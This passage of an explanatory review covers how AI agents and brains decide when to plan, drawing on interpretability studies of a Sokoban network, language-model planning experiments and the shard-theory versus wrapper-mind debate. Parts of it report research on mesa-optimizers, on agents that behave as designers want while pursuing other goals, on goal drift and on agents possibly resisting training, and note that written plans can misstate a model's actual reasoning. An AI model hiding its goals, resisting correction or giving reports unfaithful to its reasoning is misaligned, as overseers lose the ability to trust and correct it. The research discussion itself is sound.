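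The experiments also make the selector's job easier than it would be elsewhere. Because the planner has a perfect model, the selector never has to account for planner errors, which is half of the problem in the theories based on uncertainty and reliability. The researchers chose the selector's inputs by hand, including the distance to the goal, which an agent may not always know. Nothing in the task changed while the agent was planning. Planning time grew only in proportion to the length of the plan, whereas the time needed for a full search grows much faster with depth. Labiosa and Hanna suggest learned models and more flexible inputs as next steps, and ask whether the selector would return to planning if the reactive policy became worse.

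### Language models that write plans

A large language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it controls an agent, it can write a plan before giving its next action or give the action straight away. Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Plan*, studied this choice mainly in Crafter, a survival game in which the agent gathers resources, makes tools and fights creatures. The model received a written description of its surroundings, and its latest plan stayed in its input until it wrote another.

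Paglieri and colleagues define the benefit of planning differently from most theories of arbitration:

gain = expected value with a new plan − expected value with the current plan

The alternative to planning here is to continue with an old plan, not to act from habit. The downsides of planning include the tokens the model has to generate, any delay, and the instability that comes from changing plans too often. Delay carried no penalty in these experiments because the game waited for the model.

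The researchers first instructed a model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to plan at fixed intervals. It scored highest when it planned every few steps. Planning at every step used more than three times as much text as planning every four steps and gave a lower score. In a second task, the model had to find a route through a network of points while seeing only the nearby ones. It was most likely to return to the point it had just left when it planned at every step, which suggests that each new plan tended to undo the last.

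The best interval between plans varied with the model and the task. A smaller model got rapidly worse at Crafter the more often it planned, and a stronger model did best on the route-finding task when it planned once or not at all. Telling a model to plan only when necessary did not work well, because it usually planned either at every step or never.

Paglieri and colleagues therefore trained a model with 8 billion parameters in two stages. It first learned to imitate 1,024 games played by the larger model, which had planned every 2 to 12 steps. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for progress in the game. For comparison, they trained another copy on the same games with the plans removed. The table also includes models that skipped the imitation stage.

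| Model and training | When it planned | Score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion, no further training | Never | 0.343 | 560 |
| 70 billion, no further training | Every four steps | 0.379 | 11,511 |
| 70 billion, no further training | Every step | 0.349 | 38,836 |
| 8 billion, imitation only | Never | 0.286 | 992 |
| 8 billion, imitation only | When it chose | 0.343 | 1,870 |
| 8 billion, reward only | Never | 0.274 | 505 |
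| 8 billion, reward only | When it chose | 0.210 | 10,819 |
| 8 billion, imitation and reward | Never | 0.298 | 878 |
| 8 billion, imitation and reward | When it chose | 0.387 | 1,714 |

The small model with both stages of training slightly outscored the large one and generated 85% less text than the large model's best version. When trained with reward alone, without examples to imitate, the model that could plan wrote a great deal and did worse than the one that could not plan.

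These results show that the trained model benefited from its plans, but they are weaker evidence that it benefited from choosing when to make them, because the comparison did not include a model with the same training that planned on a fixed schedule. The plans may also have helped by serving as memory, since the model could see at most 16 past observations. Some direct evidence on timing comes from another language model, which judged that events justified 35% of new plans before the reward stage and 41% after it.

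Paglieri and colleagues first penalized models for long or frequent plans, but the models often stopped planning altogether, so they removed the penalty. Even without it, the final model planned less often and more briefly as it improved. In a separate test, a penalty for each token reduced planning further and left the score almost unchanged. The researchers suggest that the model had absorbed the planning into its parameters. It could equally have learned good reactions to familiar situations and no longer needed to plan.

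When people wrote the plans, the trained model found diamonds and completed the game, which it never did alone, although the successful example took about 20 attempts. The model's actions must therefore depend at least partly on what the plan says.

A written plan can still be a poor guide to how a model reached its decision. *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) examined a language model that had learned noughts and crosses through reinforcement learning. On one board with a single nought and six empty squares, the model wrote that there were two noughts and one empty square, then chose an optimal move. On another, it again misdescribed the board and chose an optimal move, but its written plan to force a win had the opponent replying on a square that was already taken. The study interprets these mistakes as a sign that the model was responding to features of the prompt rather than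 searching through the positions it described. These are only two examples, but they show that a good move does not prove that the model used the plan it wrote.

### Newer forms of adaptive planning

Labiosa and Hanna cite several other projects that teach language models when to generate reasoning. Like Paglieri and colleagues' work, these projects build the decision into the model instead of using a separate selector.

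An agent can also plan with predicted images. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes Agima, a model that reasons in words and generates pictures of where its moves would lead. The researchers first trained several versions on Sokoban puzzles with two boxes, then used reinforcement learning on puzzles with three. The versions that could generate pictures improved substantially on new puzzles, including some with four boxes, but a version without this ability did not.

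After 100 steps of this training, the agent had developed a new routine of first imagining one plan and checking where it would lead. It became better at using alternative branches to avoid likely failures, but it did not imagine more pictures in total. Training had changed where the agent used its planning, which is closer to the idea of a value of computation than simply planning more would be.

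The robot policy in *Latent Memory Palace* (2026) can take a variable number of internal reasoning steps before it acts. It took few steps while grasping or releasing an object and more while aligning the gripper or moving. When the researchers slid a block through an open gripper, the number of steps was lowest when the block was directly underneath. The number varied less in simpler tasks. The researchers describe this evidence as qualitative, and it does not show that the extra steps improved those particular movements.

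### Plans inside a Sokoban network

None of this shows whether reward can produce planning in a network that has no planner and doesn't write plans or generate pictures. Good performance alone would not prove that such a network plans, because Akam and colleagues showed that a model-free learner can imitate a planner's choices.

The best evidence comes from DRC, a network that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019 and trained to play Sokoban by model-free reinforcement learning. It contains a grid of units that matches the squares of the board. It goes through three rounds of computation before each move and carries its activity over to the next move. It solves more puzzles with extra time at the start, which suggests planning but could have another cause.

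In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) count the network as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them.

To look for plans, they used linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a network's activity. For each square, one probe predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it, if at all. Another predicted how the agent would next move onto the square. Both did far better than similar probes given only the board, so the network itself must have computed much of this information.

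Together, the predictions for all the squares usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew over successive rounds of computation, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In some puzzles, the network began with an obvious route that would not work and then replaced it with a longer one.

A probe could detect information that the network never uses, so Bush and colleagues also altered the plans. They designed puzzles with a short route and a longer one, then changed the network's activity to represent "never" on the short route and the required direction of movement at the start of the long one. As a control, they changed the activity along random directions instead. The table shows how often the agent solved the puzzle by the longer route.

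| Route and type of change | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's route, probe's direction | 95% | 90% | 99% |
| Agent's route, random direction | 34% | 30% | 28% |
| Box's route, probe's direction | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Box's route, random direction | 32% | 31% | 4% |

This is good causal evidence that the represented routes guide behaviour, but the puzzles were simple and the researchers had to block the short route again at every step. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) tested similar changes in difficult puzzles. Changing the planned direction of a box altered its movement as intended in 49% of cases. This rose to 82.5% when they counted a success in any of the three other directions that did not immediately ruin the puzzle. Changing the agent's own planned direction had much less effect. When the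 researchers stopped interfering, the network usually formed a better plan and followed that instead.

### How the network builds a plan

The probes did not show how the network constructs a route. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found that they could read the plan without a probe. The network's activity consists of 96 channels, each covering the whole board, and 59 of them represent future paths. In a channel for "down", for example, high activity on a square means a box there will move down.

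Erasing what these 59 channels had stored from earlier moves cut the rate of solved puzzles by 58%, compared with 11% for the other 37 channels. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still cut the rate by 41%, so the number of channels does not explain the difference.

The connections between channels build the path in several steps:

- The network marks possible first moves beside the boxes and possible last moves beside the targets.
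- Connections extend each path along the board, normally straight ahead and around a corner if the way is blocked.
- Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which spreads back along the path and removes its last few steps.
- If two paths leave a square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

When a box had two equally short routes to its target, one going down first and the other going right first, both routes were active in the network at the start, but soon only one remained active. When the researchers removed the connections between "down" and "right", both routes stayed active. They found the same kinds of connections in four other networks that they trained separately.

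The connections that extend a path encode which square each move leads to, so model-free training produced part of a transition model. The terms "model-free" and "model-based" can describe either how an agent learns or how it chooses, and an agent can learn in one way and choose in the other.

It is less certain whether the network carries out a search. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found no sign that it assigned a value to each plan and picked the highest, though they had low confidence in this conclusion. The later study found competing routes and a way to choose between them, but the network's activity does not add up rewards as tree search does. The agent usually takes the shorter route because that route connects the box to the target first, and the researchers could use this to make it take the longer of two routes.

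Taufeeque and colleagues nevertheless describe the network as a mesa-optimizer, a trained system that pursues a goal through internal reasoning. The evidence that it reasons internally about routes is strong, but the claim that it also has a learned value function is more open to dispute. That claim treats the activity in the path channels as a value, even though the activity does not reflect the penalty for each step.

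The network is also flexible only in how it reaches its goal. Its input includes the board but not the current value of solving the puzzle. If the reward changed after training and the network learned nothing further, it would still plan ways to put boxes on targets, and so would fail an outcome devaluation test.

### Extra time to think

If the network plans in steps, more steps should give better plans. Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five turns at the start of a puzzle, which allowed 15 extra rounds of computation. Over these rounds, the plan they decoded matched the agent's later actions more and more closely. During training, the agent became able to benefit from the extra time as the network's representation of plans became more accurate.

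In the 2024 study, six extra steps raised the success rate by a modest 4.7%, and more than 16 caused a slight drop. Extra time helped most in puzzles with long solutions and in those where putting the first box on a target too soon would block the others. Without the extra time, the network tended to push that first box about four steps too early.

The agent also sometimes gains time to plan before a move that it cannot undo by walking in a circle back to where it started. Its plan changes 60% faster during these circles than at other times, although every step slightly reduces its reward. To test whether the agent needed the movement or only the time, Taufeeque and colleagues trained it with an option to stand still, which reduced the reward less than walking did. Standing still replaced some of the circling, but the total number of steps spent on the two stayed the same.

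This resembles how inexperienced rats pause at a junction in a maze. However, the network has no separate habit system, since it carries out the same computation before every move. It has learned when to delay an irreversible action so that the computation can continue.

Planning can also continue while the agent is making moves. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) compared Sokoban networks that carried their activity from one move to the next with networks that started afresh at each move. Those that carried their activity over did better at every size tested. An agent that keeps an unfinished plan does not have to complete it before acting, so planning delays its actions less.

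### Planning beyond Sokoban

Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a simple version of Pac-Man, and in a different type of network that played Sokoban. They leave open whether an ordinary agent would learn to plan in an ordinary environment. Sokoban strongly rewards foresight, and its moves affect only neighbouring squares, which suits a network whose units are laid out like the board.

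Language models, which are trained very differently, provide some evidence. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the model represented a goal for a line of text in advance and used it to shape the words leading up to that goal. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) reports an independent replication in models that anyone can download, and cites other work in which planning for rhymes appeared to emerge as models became larger.

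As with the Sokoban network, detecting a plan in a language model's activity does not show that the model uses it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) distinguishes between activity that predicts later text and activity that causes it. To test for causation, researchers copy activity from one run of the model into another and see whether the later text changes. Choosing a word before the end of a line is also much simpler than comparing several sequences of actions, so these results are better evidence that language models look ahead than that they search.

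## What the brain theories suggest about planning in a trained AI

The theories of arbitration describe animals and people, but most of their variables apply to any agent that can either react or plan. A simple rule combines them. The agent should plan when:

(e_react − e_plan) × L > c

Here e_react is the probability that the reactive policy picks the wrong action, and e_plan is the probability that planning does. L is the loss from a wrong action, and c is the penalty for planning. Each theory covers part of this rule. Daw, Niv and Dayan compare how accurate the two controllers are likely to be, and Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty do the same using recent errors. Keramati and colleagues include L and c but assume that e_plan is zero. In Kool and colleagues' proposal, the agent learns from experience which kind of control is usually worth using.

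Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's computers is about to run a command. The numbers below are invented, and L, c and the expected saving are in minutes of work.

| Situation | e_react | e_plan | L | c | Expected saving | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar command, easy to undo | 5% | 1% | 10 | 1 | 0.4 | React |
| The same command, hard to undo | 5% | 1% | 600 | 1 | 24 | Plan |
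| Easy to undo, with faster planning | 5% | 1% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.4 | Plan |
| Unfamiliar computer, good world model | 40% | 1% | 10 | 1 | 3.9 | Plan |
| Unfamiliar computer, poor world model | 40% | 40% | 600 | 1 | 0 | React |
| Familiar computer, goal has just changed | 90% | 5% | 10 | 1 | 8.5 | Plan |

In the fifth row, planning is no better than reacting, however much is at stake. The agent should probably gather information or ask for help, but the rule does not cover those options.

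### How strong the evidence is for each condition

The theories imply that an AI should plan when its reactive policy is uncertain. Animals seem to do this. According to *Navigation through the complex world* (2023), practised animals lose their fixed routine and start to hesitate at the choice point again when experimenters change the rewarded choice without warning. But overtraining often fails to produce habits, and Daw and colleagues' theory can fit both the presence and the absence of habits, depending on the amount of search noise.

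The clearest evidence from artificial agents is that Labiosa and Hanna's selector did much worse overall without its uncertainty score. But the researchers supplied that score, and an AI may not learn to use such a signal on its own. *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (Upreti, Sypherd and Belle, 2026) reviews evidence that language models' stated confidence is related to whether they are right. It also cites tests of sixteen models from eight laboratories in which the models often failed to use information they had about their own reliability when choosing what to do.

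High stakes should also favour planning. People planned more in the spaceship task when its rewards were five times as large, but not reliably more in the original two-step task, where planning brings almost no extra reward. The rule predicts this contrast, because a larger L makes no difference when planning and reacting are equally good. Still, the evidence comes from one pair of experiments. Research on artificial agents has mostly varied how much time or computation planning takes, rather than how much a mistake matters. The closest parallel is the Sokoban network, which sometimes walks in a circle before a move it cannot undo.

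An AI should plan more when time or tokens are plentiful. The evidence that planning adjusts in this way is clearer in artificial systems than in people. People plan less under time pressure or while remembering numbers, but they may be unable to plan in those conditions. Labiosa and Hanna's planner worked equally well however large the penalty for planning was, so when their selector used it less at higher penalties, it was responding to the penalty itself. Language-model agents often lack this flexibility. Upreti and colleagues describe agents that run their full sequence of reasoning steps even for simple questions, and propose measuring whether the length of a run changes with the difficulty of the task.

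An AI should also plan more when its world model is reliable. This condition has the most consistent support from brain research. People planned less when transitions became more random, and several scanning studies found signals in the prefrontal cortex for each controller's reliability. The evidence from AI is weaker. Random disturbances made Labiosa and Hanna's selector plan less, but its planner had a perfect world model, so the selector never had to recognize a bad one. In an unfamiliar situation, an AI's world model and its reactive policy could both be wrong. Labiosa and Hanna cite earlier work in which learned world models did better than reactive policies in situations outside their training, which suggests planning would keep some advantage.

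Frequent changes of goal favour planning because a reactive policy that suits one goal may be wrong for the next. People in Lee's task planned more when they needed a particular colour of coin, and rats that work for two different foods tend to stay sensitive to devaluation. There is good evidence that changing goals keep behaviour flexible, but flexible behaviour does not always require planning. *Predictive representations* (2024) explains that a successor representation also adjusts immediately if only the rewards change. An AI that pursues many goals in one unchanging world might therefore learn to store predictions instead of searching.

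### When planning should retreat

Practice on a stable task reduces e_react, so planning gradually stops being worth the extra computation. Training the reactive policy on the planner's outputs should have the same effect, because it brings e_react down towards e_plan.

On the unfamiliar computer with a good world model, the two error rates differ by 39 percentage points. If every 100 examples from the planner halve this difference, planning stops being worthwhile after about 200 examples when a mistake wastes 10 minutes, and after about 800 when it wastes 600 minutes. An AI should therefore keep planning for longer on tasks where mistakes waste more time, even if it practises them just as often.

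The reactive policy also copies the planner's mistakes. Once both make the same errors, planning brings no benefit however high the stakes, even though both may perform poorly.

The evidence that animals and people plan less with practice is mixed. Rats sometimes stay goal-directed through 100 sessions, and the best evidence for habits in people comes from tests that give them very little time to respond. The decline in planning is clearer in artificial agents. Labiosa and Hanna's selector stopped using the planner as the reactive policy learned from it, and Paglieri and colleagues' language model wrote fewer and shorter plans as it improved.

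A selector that relies on uncertainty may choose planning too rarely, because a change of goal need not raise the reactive policy's uncertainty. If Labiosa and Hanna's networks had all learned one move for an old goal, and their inputs did not include the goal, they would still agree after the goal changed. The selector would then choose the reactive policy in a case like the last row of the table, where planning is far better. An overtrained rat that keeps pressing a lever for unwanted pellets may have the same problem. To avoid it, an AI would need a trigger for planning that responds to new information about its goals as well as to unfamiliar situations.

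### Where the analogy with the brain breaks down

Brains need energy and time to think, and their working memory is limited. Training determines how much these constraints affect an AI's behaviour. Labiosa and Hanna penalized planning, while Paglieri and colleagues trained their final model without a penalty. Electricity and computing time cost the operator money, but they don't lead the AI to plan less unless its training includes them or its designers impose a limit. The brain theories can therefore suggest whether a change will increase or decrease planning, but not how much a particular AI will plan.

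The theories also usually assume separate controllers for habitual and goal-directed behavior, whereas one artificial network may contain both. The Sokoban network runs the same computation before every move, so it has no separate planner to switch on. Researchers could still measure how much it depends on planning by stopping the computation early and checking whether the next move changes.

A language model's visible reasoning may not be the planning that selects its action. The model that played noughts and crosses chose good moves after describing the board incorrectly, so its written plan probably did not determine those moves. A model can also reason without writing anything, and a count of written tokens would miss this reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning for Latent-Space Thinking in LLMs* (2025), researchers trained models to take intermediate steps as lists of numbers instead of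 words. A second model estimated how much reward each hidden step was likely to bring, and training favoured steps with higher estimates.

A learned trigger for planning can also fail in unfamiliar situations, where an AI most needs to plan. Even an uncertainty score like the one Labiosa and Hanna used could fail there, because several networks with similar training can agree on the same wrong move. Animals may make similar errors, but a rat normally keeps learning from what happens next, while a deployed AI may get no further training to correct its trigger.

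### Two views of what training produces

AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, disagree about what would control planning in a highly capable AI. Some think training produces many situation-specific influences on behaviour, which use planning when it helps. Others think training pushes an AI towards planning for a single objective in every situation.

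The first view comes from shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed in 2022. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, defines a shard as an influence on decisions that forms through reinforcement and becomes active in certain contexts. For example, when someone finds a friend's smile rewarding, the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend, and makes those thoughts more likely in similar situations. David Udell's *Shard Theory: An Overview* extends the theory to reinforcement-learning agents in general.

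A shard differs from a habit in that it can guide planning. When a friend moves to another city, someone may plan a train journey to see them, which a fixed response to the old meeting place could not produce. Shard theory is closer to Cushman and Morris's idea that habit selects a goal and planning finds a way to reach it.

The case for shard theory starts from how training works. Reward can only strengthen computations that were active when the agent earned it, so what the agent learns is tied to particular situations. A critic replying to *In Defense of Wrapper-Minds*, an essay by Thane Ruthenis, argues that quick responses are enough for most of these situations, and that a single further rule, to think carefully when the situation is strange, could trigger general planning for the rest. The agent could then store the result as a new quick response and return to its usual behaviour.

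The critic also argues that good performance in training does not reveal an agent's goals. Agents with different goals could behave identically during training, and training cannot favour one over another if they earn the same reward. Evolution, for example, selected humans for genetic success but produced people who use their ability to plan for many goals that have little to do with it.

Ruthenis defends the opposite view, that varied enough training pushes an agent towards becoming a "wrapper-mind", whose general planning ability serves one fixed objective. Ruthenis accepts that planning is slow, that quick rules often work just as well, and that shards are a real stage in an agent's development, but argues that every such rule pursues something that only usually goes with reward. If the training environments are varied enough, the agent will eventually meet a situation where following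 a given rule doesn't lead to reward, and training will correct it. In the limit, the only agent that needs no further correction is one that represents the objective itself and works towards it everywhere.

In the replies, Ruthenis gives another version of the argument, based on limited memory. An agent in a sufficiently varied world cannot store a good rule for every situation, so it must work out new rules as it goes. The part of the agent that produces these rules must be able to override old ones that no longer serve the objective. Training would then keep adjusting this part towards the objective, although Ruthenis expects the match to be imperfect, with the agent possibly aiming at something slightly different.

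Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, give a more precise account of when training should favour search. They compare two ways of using a limited amount of optimization, which they measure by how many times it halves the set of possibilities. Training can tune the agent's responses directly, or it can build an agent that searches for good actions itself. Suppose the environment has N kinds of situation that each need a completely different policy. The best amount of search, x, then maximizes:

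(P − f(x)) / N + x

P is the total optimization available during training, and f(x) is the amount needed to build an agent that can do x units of search. Training must divide the remaining P − f(x) among all N situations, but the agent can use all x units in each one.

For example, let P be 100 and f(x) be x². With 2 kinds of situation, the best amount of search is 1 unit, and training should put almost all its effort into tuned responses. With 10 kinds, the best amount is 5 units, and with 20 or more it is 10, which leaves nothing for tuning. Hubinger and colleagues call their formula a toy model, and the result depends on the unrealistic assumption that a response learned in one situation is useless in all the others.

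A limit on complexity can favour search even in a single environment. A complete list of turns through a long maze takes more space to store than a short program that finds a path through any maze. But training may not find a search algorithm, because it usually improves a network by small steps, and half of a search algorithm may bring no benefit. Hubinger and colleagues also expected tuned responses to dominate when developers use far more computation to train a system than to run it, as was usual in 2019. That is less typical now that some models reason at length before answering.

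The argument about search is stronger than the argument for a single objective. A varied world gives an agent a reason to plan, but the plans could serve different goals in different situations. To get from search to a wrapper-mind, training must also remove every goal that differs from the objective, and do so before the agent's behaviour stops providing useful corrections. The critic doubts that training would manage this and suggests it could take a trillion episodes. Ruthenis replies that an agent would not be able to resist training at first, so training would have time to keep correcting it.

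The brain evidence addresses part of this disagreement by showing that a capable agent can combine general planning with situation-specific responses, and need not plan all the time. Ostlund and Balleine's finding that free food can bring an action to a rat's mind fits the view that situations help determine what an agent considers. Shard theory may still exaggerate how much values depend on context. ErisApprentice (2024), in *Shard Theory - is it true for humans?*, argues that the theory's emphasis on context resembles conditioning but neglects top-down influences in the brain, which could make values more general.

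The brain evidence doesn't show whether enough training would unite an agent's goals. A devaluation test can show that a rat presses a lever because it wants the pellet, but not whether all its wants serve one larger objective. Ruthenis agrees that humans are not wrapper-minds but treats them as a case where the process stopped partway, so they don't settle the question either. No rat or person has had training as varied as the argument requires.

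### A devaluation test for an AI

Outcome devaluation could show whether an AI's action depends on the current value of its outcome. Suppose an agent learns that one button earns red tokens and another earns blue tokens, and that both can be exchanged for points. Researchers stop all training and move the agent to a place without buttons, where it finds that red tokens no longer earn points. When it returns to the buttons, neither produces any tokens. If the agent is goal-directed, it should press the button for red tokens less often from the start.

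For some copies of the agent, the researchers should devalue the blue tokens instead, so that a preference for one button cannot explain the result. They should also check that each copy has learned which button earned which token and what the devalued token is now worth.

A devaluation test requires an agent that can detect the change in the outcome's value. If the researchers only changed a reward number in the training program, a network that was no longer learning could not detect the change, and its continued pressing would not show how it had chosen the action. Moving a reward and then retraining the agent is not a devaluation test either. In *Temporally Extended Successor Representations* (2022), agents learned to reach a reward over 10,000 episodes and had another 10,000 to relearn after it moved. That measures how quickly they relearn, not whether they adjust at once.

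In *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, Schulz and Scheuber (2026) propose a fuller version of this test to study compulsive behaviour, but do not run it. They would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy for a long time, devalue an outcome either through experience or by telling the agent, and then test both copies without feedback. The results could distinguish between two explanations for why an agent keeps responding after the outcome is devalued.

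| Test | Weak goal-directed control | Excess habit |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent keep responding after brief training? | Yes, about as much as after long training | No, only after long training |
| Does it know which response earns which outcome? | Poorly | Well |
| Does silencing the link from cue to response restore sensitivity? | No | Yes |

The last test would be the most informative because it changes the network without changing the agent's input. But researchers would have to find the link and silence it separately, which may be impossible if the same connections serve both kinds of control.

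### What could confound the test

A language model might stop responding for a devalued outcome, or continue "out of habit", because its training text describes animals and people doing so in experiments like this one. Schulz and Scheuber suggest comparing the trained agent with a copy that is only given a description of the training. If both behave the same way, the result does not show that the training mattered. None of the studies of text-trained machines in their review had ruled out the text as the source of the behavior. Rewards could also strengthen a character that the model learned from text, such as someone who acts compulsively, without producing a habit in the usual sense.

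Telling the agent that red tokens are worthless is also a problem, because the agent may treat the sentence as an instruction to avoid the red button, which it could follow without working out what the button brings. Letting the agent discover the new value away from the buttons gives better evidence of planning, because to avoid the red button it must then combine what it knows about the button with what it separately learned about the tokens.

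Researchers may also devalue the wrong outcome. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. The agent may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things. If researchers made doors worthless and the agent kept approaching them, its behavior would look habitual, even though it could be goal-directed pursuit of red things.

Poor ability can hide a goal as well. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) warns that an agent may fail consistently because a task is too hard, not because it has no goal. The study therefore changes the layout of a grid while keeping its difficulty the same. It also notes that an agent with other goals may behave as its designers want when this is useful to it. A good result on one test therefore does not reveal what the agent ultimately pursues.

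An agent that passes the test may still not be planning, since a successor representation would also make it immediately stop pressing the red button. Researchers could distinguish the two by keeping the value of the tokens the same and changing a later step on the way to them.

### Published tests that come close

The closest result comes from agents built with both habits and planning. In *Habits and goals in synergy* (2023), agents learned through reward to leave an area by either of two exits. The researchers then gave them an image of a place to reach, without further training. Success rates in five versions of this test ranged from 97.4% to 100%, with 32 agents making six attempts each. This shows that an agent can apply what it learned during habitual training to a new goal. But the researchers set the goal and had the agents use their planning method to reach it, so the agents did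 not have to notice that an old outcome had lost its value or override a habit themselves.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) changed language models' goals during tasks such as managing investments, where the goal could be profit or low emissions. When the change was the only pressure on a model and the model later misstated its goal, it nearly always described a mixture of the old and new goals. An old goal can evidently persist after a change, but this part of the study measured what the models said their goals were, not whether they kept repeating a trained action. The models may also have mixed the goals because both were still in the text they were reading.

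Researchers have also tested language models for signs of a world model. Schulz and Scheuber cite a study in which GPT-3 showed signs of planning in a choice task, although its training data might have included similar tasks. *Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) reports that language models improved after exploring without reward, and improved further once rewards began, as Tolman's rats did. But neither result shows what a model would do if an outcome lost its value after long training.

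Upreti and colleagues propose testing agents that use software tools by inserting different kinds of errors into a tool's replies. An agent that repeats the same request would count as model-free, and one that identifies the error and changes its approach would count as model-based. This is a useful test of flexibility, but it cannot distinguish planning from a learned rule such as "after this error, use the other tool". Akam and colleagues found the same problem in the two-step task.

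In experiments on people, old responses showed mainly under time pressure, which suggests one more change to the design. Researchers could let one copy of an AI reason before it presses a button and require another to answer immediately. If only the second kept pressing for red tokens, long training would have left a reactive response that reasoning can override. To attribute that response to the amount of training, they would also need to show that it was weaker after brief training.
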